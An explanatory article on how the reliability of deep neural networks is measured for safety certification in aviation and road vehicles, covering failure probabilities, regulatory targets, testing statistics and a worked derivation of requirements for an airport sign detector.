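# Reliability measures for deep neural networks in safety-critical certification

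## Failure rates, failure probabilities and certification targets

Reliability measures for deep neural networks estimate how often a network will give a wrong output in service. These estimates matter most in aircraft, road vehicles and industrial plant, where regulators or assessors must accept the equipment before people depend on it, and rules commonly limit how often dangerous failures may occur. Engineers have established methods for showing that a processor chip or a hydraulic valve stays within such a limit, but no agreed method for a neural network.

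### A fixed function learned from examples

A deep neural network is a function with many layers of numerical parameters. A training procedure adjusts these parameters until the outputs match a large collection of examples, such as photographs that people have labelled "No Entry sign" or "no sign". The parameters then stay fixed unless the system keeps learning in use. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the trained network is therefore deterministic. If it mislabels an image once, it will mislabel that same image every time.

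This sits oddly with the idea of a failure probability, since nothing in the function is random. The chance comes from outside. Nobody can predict which images a camera will deliver, but some are more likely than others, and adding up the probabilities of all the images on which the network is wrong gives a probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) · 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)]

Here x runs over every possible input, P(x) is the chance of meeting that input, f(x) is the network's output and y(x) is the correct output. The bracketed term is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they agree. For a classifier, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. Machine-learning researchers call the same sum the generalisation error, which is the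 expected error on new inputs, with every mistake counted as one.

The pmi depends on the distribution P(x), which is the operational profile. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of daylight images and 10% of night images. In a delivery van that does 90% of its driving by day, the pmi is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. In a taxi that works 80% of its hours at night, the same network has a pmi of 8.2%. A pmi is therefore incomplete without a stated operational profile.

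### Faults, failures and the units for counting them

A fault is a defect or disturbance in the hardware, such as a particle strike that flips one bit in a memory chip. A failure is an output that violates the requirement, such as "road clear" when a pedestrian is crossing. Many faults never lead to a failure, because the flipped bit is in a value that hardly affects the result. Many failures also occur when the hardware is working correctly.

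The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "failure" more narrowly. In its guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, while a mistake in requirements or design is an "error". A network that mislabels a sign on healthy hardware does not clearly fit either category, because nothing has stopped working and there may be no identifiable mistake. Pai treats every incorrect response as a failure, which is the more practical convention for measurement.

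The appropriate measure of failure depends on how the system operates. A nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system acts only when needed, so engineers measure its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. One failure in 10,000 demands is a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Flight-control software runs continuously, so engineers use a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. Both examples come from *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020), which treats camera-based classifiers as on-demand systems, with each image as one demand. On that reading, pfd and pmi are the same quantity.

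Hardware failure rates are so small that component data usually list them in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour (In Compliance Magazine). A chip rated at 50 FIT fails on average once in 20 million hours of operation.

Any claim about these numbers needs a statistical confidence, because nobody can observe the true value. Suppose a shutdown system passes 300 randomly drawn test demands without a failure. If its true pfd were 1%, it would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is below 1%. The 1% is a bound on the system's pfd, and the 95% is the strength of the evidence for that bound. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in the assessor's beliefs about it. People easily confuse a system's reliability with the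 confidence in a claim about it, but more testing raises only the confidence.

### How the targets follow from severity

Safety rules tie the permitted frequency of an event to the harm it does. In aviation the event is a failure condition, meaning an effect on the aircraft or the people in or near it to which one or more failures or errors contribute. The highest average probability that the rules allow for it is its quantitative safety objective. For large aeroplanes the FAA gives these limits:

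| Severity | Typical effect | Regulatory term | Limit per flight hour | Same limit in FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | Probable | 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

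The figures are averages. An analyst normally divides the probability of the failure condition on a typical flight by the length of that flight, so 4 × 10⁻⁹ on a four-hour flight comes to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA also allows some leeway. For the two strictest classes, it will consider a result within a factor of three of the limit to be "on the order of" the limit, and for minor failure conditions it asks for no calculation.

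The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same four limits, and its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* explains the origin of the last one. Past records indicated roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, with aircraft systems responsible for about a tenth. New designs were expected to do no worse, so the limit for all system-caused accidents together was 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that total would have required a numerical analysis of every system on the aeroplane, so the rule-makers assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA traces the scheme to British work on Concorde in the 1960s.

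The 10⁻⁹ limit therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the FAA states explicitly that the values are not accident-rate goals. The design must also ensure that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, whatever the probability of that failure. This seems to rule out any design in which one wrong output from one network could by itself destroy the aeroplane, however low the network's measured error rate. Pai points out that, in conventional systems, engineers have allocated and verified the numerical objectives only for hardware. Software instead receives a development assurance level, which grades the rigour of the development process and has no failure probability attached.

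Targets for road vehicles depend on more than severity. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D, based on severity, exposure (how often the hazardous driving situation arises) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avert the harm). Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, works through an adaptive cruise control that stays engaged on a tight exit ramp and may run into the car ahead. The severity is in the top class, but the situation is uncommon and the method assumes that the driver can cope, so the hazard falls below the lowest ASIL for this scenario. The standard takes the worst case over all driving situations, which may bring the rating back up. Even so, Van Eikema Hommes doubts that anyone has good evidence for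 the controllability score, and the same doubt applies to any target based on it.

The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) lists the numerical limits by ASIL: at most 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. Ten FIT is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 4 × 10⁸ hours, so even ASIL D allows about four violations of a single safety goal per year across the fleet. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes the metric as an average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime, a measure that reliability engineers had not commonly used before. The hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018) covers random hardware failures but not the system's nominal performance, which is how well it does its job when nothing has broken.

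IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics from which ISO 26262 derives, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) lists their maximum failure rates, which fall by a factor of ten per level from 10,000 FIT (failures per billion hours) at SIL 1 to 10 FIT at SIL 4. For equipment that acts only on demand, the standard instead limits the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which must be below 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. The two SIL 4 limits are nearly equivalent for a protection system that is needed once a year, or every 8,760 hours. If it fails on one demand in 10,000, it leaves a dangerous situation unchecked about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, or 11 FIT.

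### From errors per image to errors per hour

The same step, multiplying a probability per use by the number of uses per hour, converts a network's test error rate into an hourly rate. A camera that supplies 30 images a second supplies 108,000 an hour. With an error probability of 10⁻⁴ per image, which would be very good for a classifier of natural scenes, the network mislabels 108,000 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 11 images an hour. A limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour would permit an error probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

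The network's rate of 11 wrong images an hour is a billion times the target, but many of these mistakes are harmless. For example, the car still brakes if the network labels a van as a lorry. Dong and colleagues distinguish reliability claims, which concern failures in general, from safety claims, which concern only the failures that matter for safety. A pmi that counts every mislabelled image belongs with the reliability claims.

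Systems also rarely act on a single image. Pai analyses an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground, in which a network detects the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. The software after the network checks a run of 12 images and confirms a sign only if enough of them contain a detection, so it can still confirm a sign that the network misses in one image. The safety assessment rates a lost alert as minor because the pilot is also supposed to be watching for the signs.

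Errors on video images tend to cluster, because neighbouring images are nearly identical and a deterministic function tends to treat near-identical inputs alike. Eleven wrong images in an hour may be isolated errors, or they may be a third of a second in which the network misses the same sign eleven times in a row. The hourly average is the same in both cases, but the second is more dangerous. If errors on successive images were independent, the chance of missing a sign in all 12 images would be (10⁻⁴)¹² = 10⁻⁴⁸, which is not credible. Converting errors per hour into dangerous events per hour therefore requires a model of the whole system and of how errors cluster, and the pmi provides neither.

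### Errors on healthy hardware and errors from hardware faults

These calculations assume that the computer executes the network correctly. If the label is still wrong, the error lies in the function the network learned, because training did not generalize to that input. Every vehicle in the fleet that runs the same network will repeat the error whenever it receives the same input, and two identical copies running side by side will give the same wrong answer.

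A hardware fault can also corrupt an otherwise correct computation. A bit flips in a stored parameter or an arithmetic unit and changes the label, often without triggering an alarm. Engineers call this silent data corruption. If the fault was transient, running the same image again restores the correct answer, and a duplicate processor that compares results has a good chance of catching the discrepancy. If the system recorded its inputs, investigators can replay them on a sound machine after an incident. The error came from the network if it recurs; otherwise the hardware is the likely cause.

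The older methods work well for hardware failures. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* computes a circuit's failure rate by multiplying each component's size, its raw fault rate per megabit and the share of its faults that corrupt the output, then adding the results. For example, if an 8-megabit memory has a raw rate of 500 FIT per megabit and one bit flip in a hundred changes the output, the memory contributes 8 × 500 × 0.01 = 40 FIT, which is too much for ASIL D but acceptable for ASIL B.

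*Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) converts the ASIL D limit into a limit per inference, which is one pass of an input through the network. At 0.3 milliseconds per inference, the permitted probability of silent data corruption is between 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, depending on the size of the accelerator. The network in the camera example errs with a probability of 10⁻⁴ on healthy hardware, which is about twelve orders of magnitude higher. The 10 FIT limit does not cover those errors, so a vehicle computer can meet its hardware target even if its network mislabels one image in ten.

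## Why no reliability measure has been accepted

A hardware limit that excludes the network's own errors must be paired with a limit on those errors and an agreed way to measure them. Candidate measures exist, the simplest being the pmi, but certifiers have not generally accepted any of them. Some of the reasons are decades old and apply to all software, while others arise because a network learns its function from examples.

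### Aviation grades the development process

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. Instead of a numerical limit, software receives one of the standard's five development assurance levels, from A, if its failure could be catastrophic, to E, if its failure has no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains that the standard also specifies the documents and data a developer must produce to demonstrate the required assurance.

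The committee that wrote the standard gave its reasons in the text. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes the basic one, that the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a passage in which the committee adds that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The committee also considered formulas that predict reliability from development data, such as the rate at which testers find defects, and concluded that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

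That judgment applies to the methods of 2011 and does not rule out better ones. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists software reliability models in its contents under "Alternative Methods", next to exhaustive testing and service history. An applicant could propose such a model, but the standard gives no guidance on how to do so.

The process approach has a strong record. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience without a hull loss (an accident that destroys the aircraft) in passenger service caused by software failing to implement its requirements. This excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because the software did what its requirements specified and the requirements were unsafe. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) claims more broadly that no commercial crash has ever come from a failure in software certified this way, which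 is true only if "failure" is defined as narrowly.

This record cannot be used to assign a number to each level. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), which covers the standard's previous edition, reports that there is no public evidence of the defect rate that Level A achieves, or of any difference between the five levels. One comparison of Level A and Level B code, using automated inspection, found no significant difference in anomaly rates. Aviation therefore had no existing software reliability measure to extend to neural networks.

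Networks do not fit the process approach well either. That approach relies on engineers writing down a requirement, turning it into code and checking the code against the requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's behaviour comes from its training data and that nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters. The usual check that tests have exercised all the code also becomes meaningless. The process approach is still possible for low-criticality systems, since *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* shows that a learned system can satisfy the shorter list of objectives for Level D.

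Other industries have been more willing to quantify software reliability. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4. In the 1990s, engineers estimated the reliability of the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station (Ashmore, 2014, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*). Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, defends the British nuclear sector's insistence on such assessments.

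Ashmore also shows that leaving out the software's failure probability can lead engineers to work on the wrong part of a system. Engineers calculate a system's failure probability with a fault tree, a diagram of which component failures combine to bring the system down. Suppose a system fails if valve C fails, or if the software A and its mechanical back-up B both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. Analysts without a figure for the software commonly enter an implausibly small one, such as 10⁻³¹. C then accounts for nearly all of the calculated failure probability, so engineers work on improving C. But if the software's true figure is 10⁻², and the two failures are independent, A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C. With an estimate accurate even to within a factor of ten, the engineers would have worked on the right part of the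 system.

Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, links evidence about the development process to a probability of failure. Good process evidence gives an assessor some confidence that the software contains no faults, and that confidence supports a cautious prediction of failure-free operation. If the assessor is 99% sure that a program is fault-free, the chance that it fails on the next demand is at most 1%, even if a faulty version would fail every time. This argument is of little use for a network that has already mislabelled test images, because those errors show it is imperfect. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker form, in which the process evidence gives confidence that training has reached the lowest error rate the task allows.

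### Determinism and the meaning of a failure probability

As with the pmi, the randomness in a fixed network's failure probability comes from its inputs. This answers the common objection that software cannot have a failure probability because it does not fail at random.

Ashmore compares running conventional software to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball stands for one possible input, and common inputs have more balls. For a neural network, the red balls are the inputs it gets wrong. The network is deterministic, so the colours never change, and the failure probability is the share of red balls.

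Daniels and Tudor, the most explicit critics of this reasoning, dispute the assumption that software execution is a Bernoulli process, a series of trials with two possible outcomes and the same probability of success each time. They accept the two outcomes but reject the constant probability. One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs. A tester who saw all of those runs succeed would be very confident in the program, but it would fail on the next run. Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

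Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the conditions an analyst must check before using the model. They show where the model does not apply, but they do not count against it elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini also objected, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. But Ladkin grants, in a mailing-list post titled *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal* (2022), that the warning against misusing statistics is apt and that many engineers probably make such mistakes.

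Ladkin's position in this argument is stronger for networks. The counter example depends on state, meaning information that a program carries over from one run to the next. Daniels and Tudor concede that the constant-probability assumption may hold for a simple interlock without state. As Pai notes, a feedforward network, in which data passes through the layers in only one direction, has no state either, so its output depends only on the current image.

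The leap-year example is harder to dismiss. If engineers test a network only from April to October, it may never encounter snow, and they cannot learn how it handles a snow-covered road from any number of successful tests on summer images. The problem is the sample of inputs, which must include every season if the failure probability is to cover the whole year.

Assuming that errors are independent is also a problem, because errors on video images cluster. Pai concedes this and concludes that engineers must verify the network on realistic sequences, even if they assumed independent images when they set the requirement. Zhao and colleagues cite a belief that dependence between demands has a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, though they ask for further study. That belief is hard to accept for video, since a thousand consecutive images of one road sign provide far less evidence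 than single images of a thousand signs.

### Knowing the right answer

To count failures, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a means of finding the correct output for each test input. For conventional software, the specification can serve as the oracle, but checking outputs against it can be slow. When Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm on ordinary computers, the algorithm alone could process about a million cases per second on each processor core. With the oracle, an executable version of the specification, the rate fell to 320 cases per second.

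Nobody can specify exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. If someone could, ordinary code could detect pedestrians without a neural network. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) observe in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that engineers can write down the traffic rules a network must obey, but that the rest of its specification is implicit in the training data.

People have to label the test images by hand. At ten seconds per image, a million images take about 2,800 hours. People also make mistakes and sometimes disagree about the right label. Suppose a network has a pmi of 10⁻⁴ and labellers are wrong about one image in a thousand. In a test of 100,000 images, the network makes about 10 mistakes and the labellers about 100. The network and the labellers therefore disagree on roughly 110 images, and the network's measured error rate is about eleven times its true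 rate. Rechecking those 110 images would correct most of this, but it would miss any images on which the network and the labeller made the same mistake.

Guerriero (2020), in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, tested two automatic substitutes for human labels on a network that recognised handwritten digits. One was a set of rules for spotting wrong answers, partly written by hand and partly extracted from the training data and the network's behaviour. The other was a majority vote between the network and two others. Guerriero hid the correct labels of 39,500 images and used 20,000 of the images in each trial.

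| Source of the "correct" answer | Average measured failure probability |
|---|---|
| True labels | 4.0% |
| Rules | 7.7% |
| Majority vote of three networks | 1.4% |

The rules raised false alarms and so overestimated the network's error rate. The vote missed errors because it cannot detect a mistake that most of the networks make, and its estimate was little more than a third of the true rate. An assessor would rather overestimate the error rate than underestimate it. But the experiment made the rules look better than they would in service, because two of them relied on knowing whether each digit was below five, which nobody would know in service.

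The best reply to the oracle problem is that a reliability estimate needs correct answers only for the sampled inputs, not a full specification. People can supply those answers, though this takes effort. Partial checks also help. Ashmore suggests testing whether outputs satisfy known conditions even when nobody can encode all the requirements. For a driving network, a physically impossible trajectory is wrong whatever the right one may be. Such checks catch only some failures, so they give a lower bound on the number of failures in the sample.

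### A figure that belongs to one use

A pmi describes a network under a particular operational profile, so it can change even when the network stays the same. When the days get shorter and the delivery van from the earlier example does 30% of its driving at night instead of 10%, its pmi nearly doubles, from 1.9% to 3.7% (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%).

The standard machine-learning test measures accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples that developers kept out of training. Lohn points out that developers almost always draw these examples at random from the same collection as the training data. The result therefore describes performance on that collection, but the vehicle will meet situations that the collection lacks. Lohn adds that performance tends to decline gradually as inputs become less familiar, so there may be no clear boundary at which the measured accuracy stops applying.

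A test result for one network is weak evidence about the retrained network that replaces it. Cheng and colleagues trained several networks of different sizes on the same highway data to suggest manoeuvres for a car. They then calculated the highest leftward speed that each network could suggest while another vehicle was on the car's left. The maximum was 0.47 metres per second for one network and 2.11 for a slightly larger one. Similar networks trained on the same data can therefore behave very differently in a dangerous situation.

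Daniels and Tudor conclude that a reliability claim for any software holds only for the tested version, on the tested hardware, in an identical operational profile. After any change, the count of successful runs restarts from zero unless the developer can justify keeping the old data. They cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, on which software from Ariane 4 met slightly different conditions. This rule would make large test campaigns almost worthless for a developer who retrains a network every month.

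This problem is old, and engineers have ways to reduce it. Ashmore proposes estimating the profile from stakeholders, development work and service records, then testing under several plausible profiles. Pai would state the failure probability only for a period in which the distribution of inputs is likely to remain stable. If the developer has separate error rates for day and night, an assessor can also recalculate the pmi for a new mix of day and night driving without new tests, as in the van example. This works only while those two rates stay the same, so it fails if the van moves to a country with different road signs.

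### Errors that differ in severity

Suppose two networks each read 100,000 traffic lights and make 100 mistakes, so both are 99.9% accurate. Network A reads red as green 90 times and green as red 10 times. Network B reads red as green 5 times and green as red 95 times. A car that relies on network A would run 18 times as many red lights as one that relies on network B, even though the networks are equally accurate.

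Developers can weight each error by its cost. In the sum for the pmi, the term that is 1 for any mistake then becomes a cost that depends on the kind of mistake:

expected cost = Σ P(x) · c(f(x), y(x))

If reading red as green carries a penalty of 100 and the reverse a penalty of 1, network A has an expected penalty of 0.0901 per light and network B has one of 0.00595. The ranking is now sensible, but the result is no longer a probability, so an assessor cannot compare it with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Someone also has to justify the choice of 100.

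A better solution is to keep probabilities and calculate one for each dangerous type of error. Pai does this for the airport sign detector, treating missing alerts and unnecessary alerts as separate failures. Pai criticises an earlier analysis that treated a missing alert as a loss of the whole alerting function, since an alert can be missing when all the equipment is working. The false negative rate then measures missed signs, as the share of images containing a sign in which the network fails to detect it.

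Each type of error needs its own limit, because a network that always answers "red" would never mistake a red light for green but would be useless. Pai sets requirements only for missed signs and acknowledges that they are too optimistic without matching requirements for false alarms. Separate error rates still do not fully capture severity, because harm also depends on the situation. Running a red light may be harmless at an empty junction but fatal in front of a lorry. Only an analysis of the whole system can account for such differences.

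### Two meanings of reliability

Hardware engineers and machine-learning researchers both publish figures for the "reliability" of neural networks, but the figures often measure different things. Hardware engineers count a failure when a fault makes the network's output deviate from what the fault-free network would produce, and they may not consider whether the fault-free output was correct. They may report a failure rate in FIT or the share of injected faults that cause failures, and definitions vary between studies even within this field.

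Guerriero uses "reliability" in the other sense. He starts from the standard definition, the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time under specified conditions, but replaces it with the percentage of correct predictions because a network responds on demand. By this definition, the digit network had a reliability of about 0.96. A product description could list that figure and a hardware failure rate of 10 FIT under the same heading.

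The word "confidence" causes similar trouble because in machine learning it often has nothing to do with statistical evidence. Many networks assign a probability to each possible label, and developers often call the highest one the network's confidence in its answer. Pai found that some authors in learning theory call the permitted gap between measured and true error "accuracy" and the chance of exceeding it "confidence". He renamed both so that aircraft certifiers would not misread them.

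This obstacle is the easiest to remove, because the figures for learned errors and random hardware failures can be added once both are in the same units. Pai's fault tree has one entry for errors of the sign detector and another for random hardware failures. If learned errors cause a dangerous event 10⁻⁵ times an hour and hardware faults cause one 10⁻⁸ times an hour, the total is about 10⁻⁵, and better hardware would barely reduce it.

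### The case that no new measure is needed

Zhao and colleagues argue that the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which engineers have long used for protection systems, is already a suitable measure. For a classifier, the pfd equals the pmi. They acknowledge that failure probabilities are controversial for conventional software but consider them suitable for machine learning, where the arguments are about uncertainty from the start.

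On this view, most of the other objections concern how to apply the pfd. The pfd of a nuclear shutdown system also depends on the mix of demands and changes if someone replaces the software. An engineer who cares only about dangerous mistakes can count only those as failures. Testing any system requires an oracle. The remaining problem is the lack of sufficient evidence that a network's pfd is low enough.

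The argument is convincing for a fixed network that classifies separate images in a known setting. It is weaker for continuous video, where someone must first decide whether a demand is one image, one road sign or one journey, and that choice changes the measured reliability by orders of magnitude. But making this choice is part of applying the old measure and does not require a new measure.

A lack of evidence can be a serious obstacle even when it is the only one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that the most critical software would need too much testing for its reliability to be proved statistically. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Both papers concern conventional software, and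 testing neural networks adds the expense of labelling data. Ordinary testing can demonstrate a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻² or 10⁻³, but not the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Lohn raises the more basic doubt that better evidence might simply confirm that networks fail too often. In 2020 the leading classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were wrong on more than one image in a hundred. Lohn calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the least demanding aviation limit of 10⁻³ failures per hour. Classifiers have improved since then, and the calculation treats every misclassified image as a system failure, which few designs would allow. But it identifies an obstacle other than missing evidence, and a developer who faces it needs a better network or a system that tolerates more errors.

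Aviation also has an institutional obstacle, because its software rules give a measured pfd no established role. This may be changing, since Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has criticised a draft machine learning standard for focusing on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished model.

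## Deriving a requirement for the network from a system safety target

Evaluators need a pass mark for a finished model. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence that a network in an aircraft should have, but does not specify how much is enough for a given criticality. Road vehicles have the same gap. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case template whose example claims include at most 89 crashes per million miles for the vehicle and correct identification of traffic lights in 87% of images for the network. The template does not connect the two figures, so an evaluator cannot tell whether 87% is good enough.

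In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety argument must go beyond analysing a model in isolation and connect its accuracy to the hazards of the whole system. Pai makes this connection numerically for the airport braking system, starting from the target for the cockpit alert and deriving a limit on missed signs per image and a number of test images.

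### The fault tree and the allowance for a missed sign

The program that checks the network's output confirms a No Entry sign if at least 6 images in a run of 12 contain a detection, in any order. The braking controller then sends an alert to the cockpit. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

The run of 12 images follows from the aircraft's stopping distance. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's assumed reaction time of 3 seconds. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. The system must work from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detecting the sign. That is enough time for 12 images at ten a second, the minimum frame rate that TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* lists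 for an earlier runway-sign classifier.

In a fault tree, analysts multiply the probabilities of independent causes if the event needs all of them (an AND gate). If any one cause is enough (an OR gate), they can add the probabilities, provided these are small. The braking system has a single channel with no backup, so a malfunction in any part of it makes the alert malfunction. The top of its tree is therefore an OR gate that combines malfunctions in the cockpit warning system, the braking controller and the sign detector with random hardware failures. Analysts give each cause a share of the total allowance.

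The safety assessment rates a malfunction of the alert as minor, which limits it to 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ over a four-hour flight. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) first analysed the system and allotted a tenth of this total, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to missed signs. Pai starts from this allowance and halves it to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because an aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight. He states the result per taxi operation, although the halving makes most sense if it is the limit for each sign.

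The recommended practice in aviation is to leave mistakes in ordinary code out of a fault tree, and Pai follows it for the controller's logic. He includes the network's errors, however, because they have a probability under a stated operational profile.

### From one sign to one image

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in an image that contains one. The program needs 6 detections out of 12, so it fails to confirm the sign if the network misses 7 or more. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of this:

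P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ is the probability of one particular pattern with i misses, and C(12, i) is the number of such patterns. For p = 0.1, the 792 patterns with exactly 7 misses have a total probability of 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for 8 to 12 misses raise the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. With p = 0.124, the total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the target.

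Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing and allows a true miss probability p of up to 0.124. A network that misses one image in ten would be a poor sign detector by itself, and only the vote over 12 images allows such a lenient requirement. The vote also makes the system sensitive to small changes in the network. Raising p by about a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.124, makes an unconfirmed sign four times as likely, because the main term grows with the seventh power of p.

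The requirement also depends on the voting rule. Pai considers thresholds of 5 to 7 detections. By the same formula, the network could miss about 17% of images if 5 detections were enough, but only about 8% if 7 were required. A developer with a weak network could therefore pass by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

One of the derived requirements does not fit the model it comes from. Pai limits the share of misses in a run of 12 to 0.187, which is the mean plus one standard deviation when p = 0.1. This allows at most two misses per run. A network with p exactly 0.1 and independent misses would have three or more in about 11% of runs, although the program would still confirm nearly all of those signs. If the limit applies to every run, as the wording suggests, a network that meets the main requirement will regularly violate this one.

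### How many test images the requirement needs

Testers cannot observe p directly, only the miss rate p̂ on a finite set of images. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than a tolerance ε when the test uses n independent images:

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

To keep this chance below a chosen value δ, the test needs n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) images. The gap between the required 0.1 and the maximum of 0.124 is 0.024, and Pai sets the tolerance ε to half of it, 0.012. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives n ≥ 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images after rounding up.

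A network passes this test if it misses no more than 2,639 of the 26,393 images. Its true miss probability could still be above 0.1, but there is at most one chance in a thousand that the measured miss rate is off by more than 0.012. Even at p = 0.112, the binomial formula gives about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, half the target.

Pai sets δ to the same order of magnitude as the safety objective. This seems mistaken, because δ concerns the strength of the evidence, not the system's reliability. A certifier who accepted 95% confidence would set δ = 0.05 and need only about 12,800 images.

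Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true miss probability, so it tends to overestimate the number of test samples needed. Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial distribution as an alternative, which would reduce the number to about 6,800 for a miss rate near 0.1. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples required by Hoeffding's inequality, so the method needs a large test set when the requirement leaves little margin.

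The calculation also assumes that the developer finalized the network before the test. A developer who tries ten networks on the same images and keeps the best one has ten chances of a misleading result. Dividing δ by ten corrects for this and raises the requirement to about 34,400 images. Images from the training set do not count toward this total, because the developer fitted the network to them. Bounds that use training data need a different theory.

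### When successive images fail together

Errors on video images cluster, so low sun that hides the sign in the first of the 12 images probably hides it in the others too. For the same reason, *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) rejects the independence assumption in the standard model for tracking objects from a vehicle.

The way the network's misses are grouped can have a very large effect on the braking system. In each row of this table, the network misses about one image in ten, and only the grouping differs. An approach is one run of 12 images towards one sign.

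| How the misses are grouped | Probability of an unconfirmed sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| All 12 images missed in 1% of approaches, independent misses in the rest | 0.01 | 50 times |
| All 12 missed in 10% of approaches, none in the rest | 0.1 | 500 times |
| Exactly 7 missed in 17% of approaches, none in the rest | 0.17 | About 860 times |

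The last row is the mathematical worst case because its misses fall in groups of exactly seven, the fewest that make the vote fail. That pattern is unlikely, but the second row is plausible and exceeds the target by a factor of 50. The target allows only one wholly missed sign in 5,000, even if the network is perfect on all the others.

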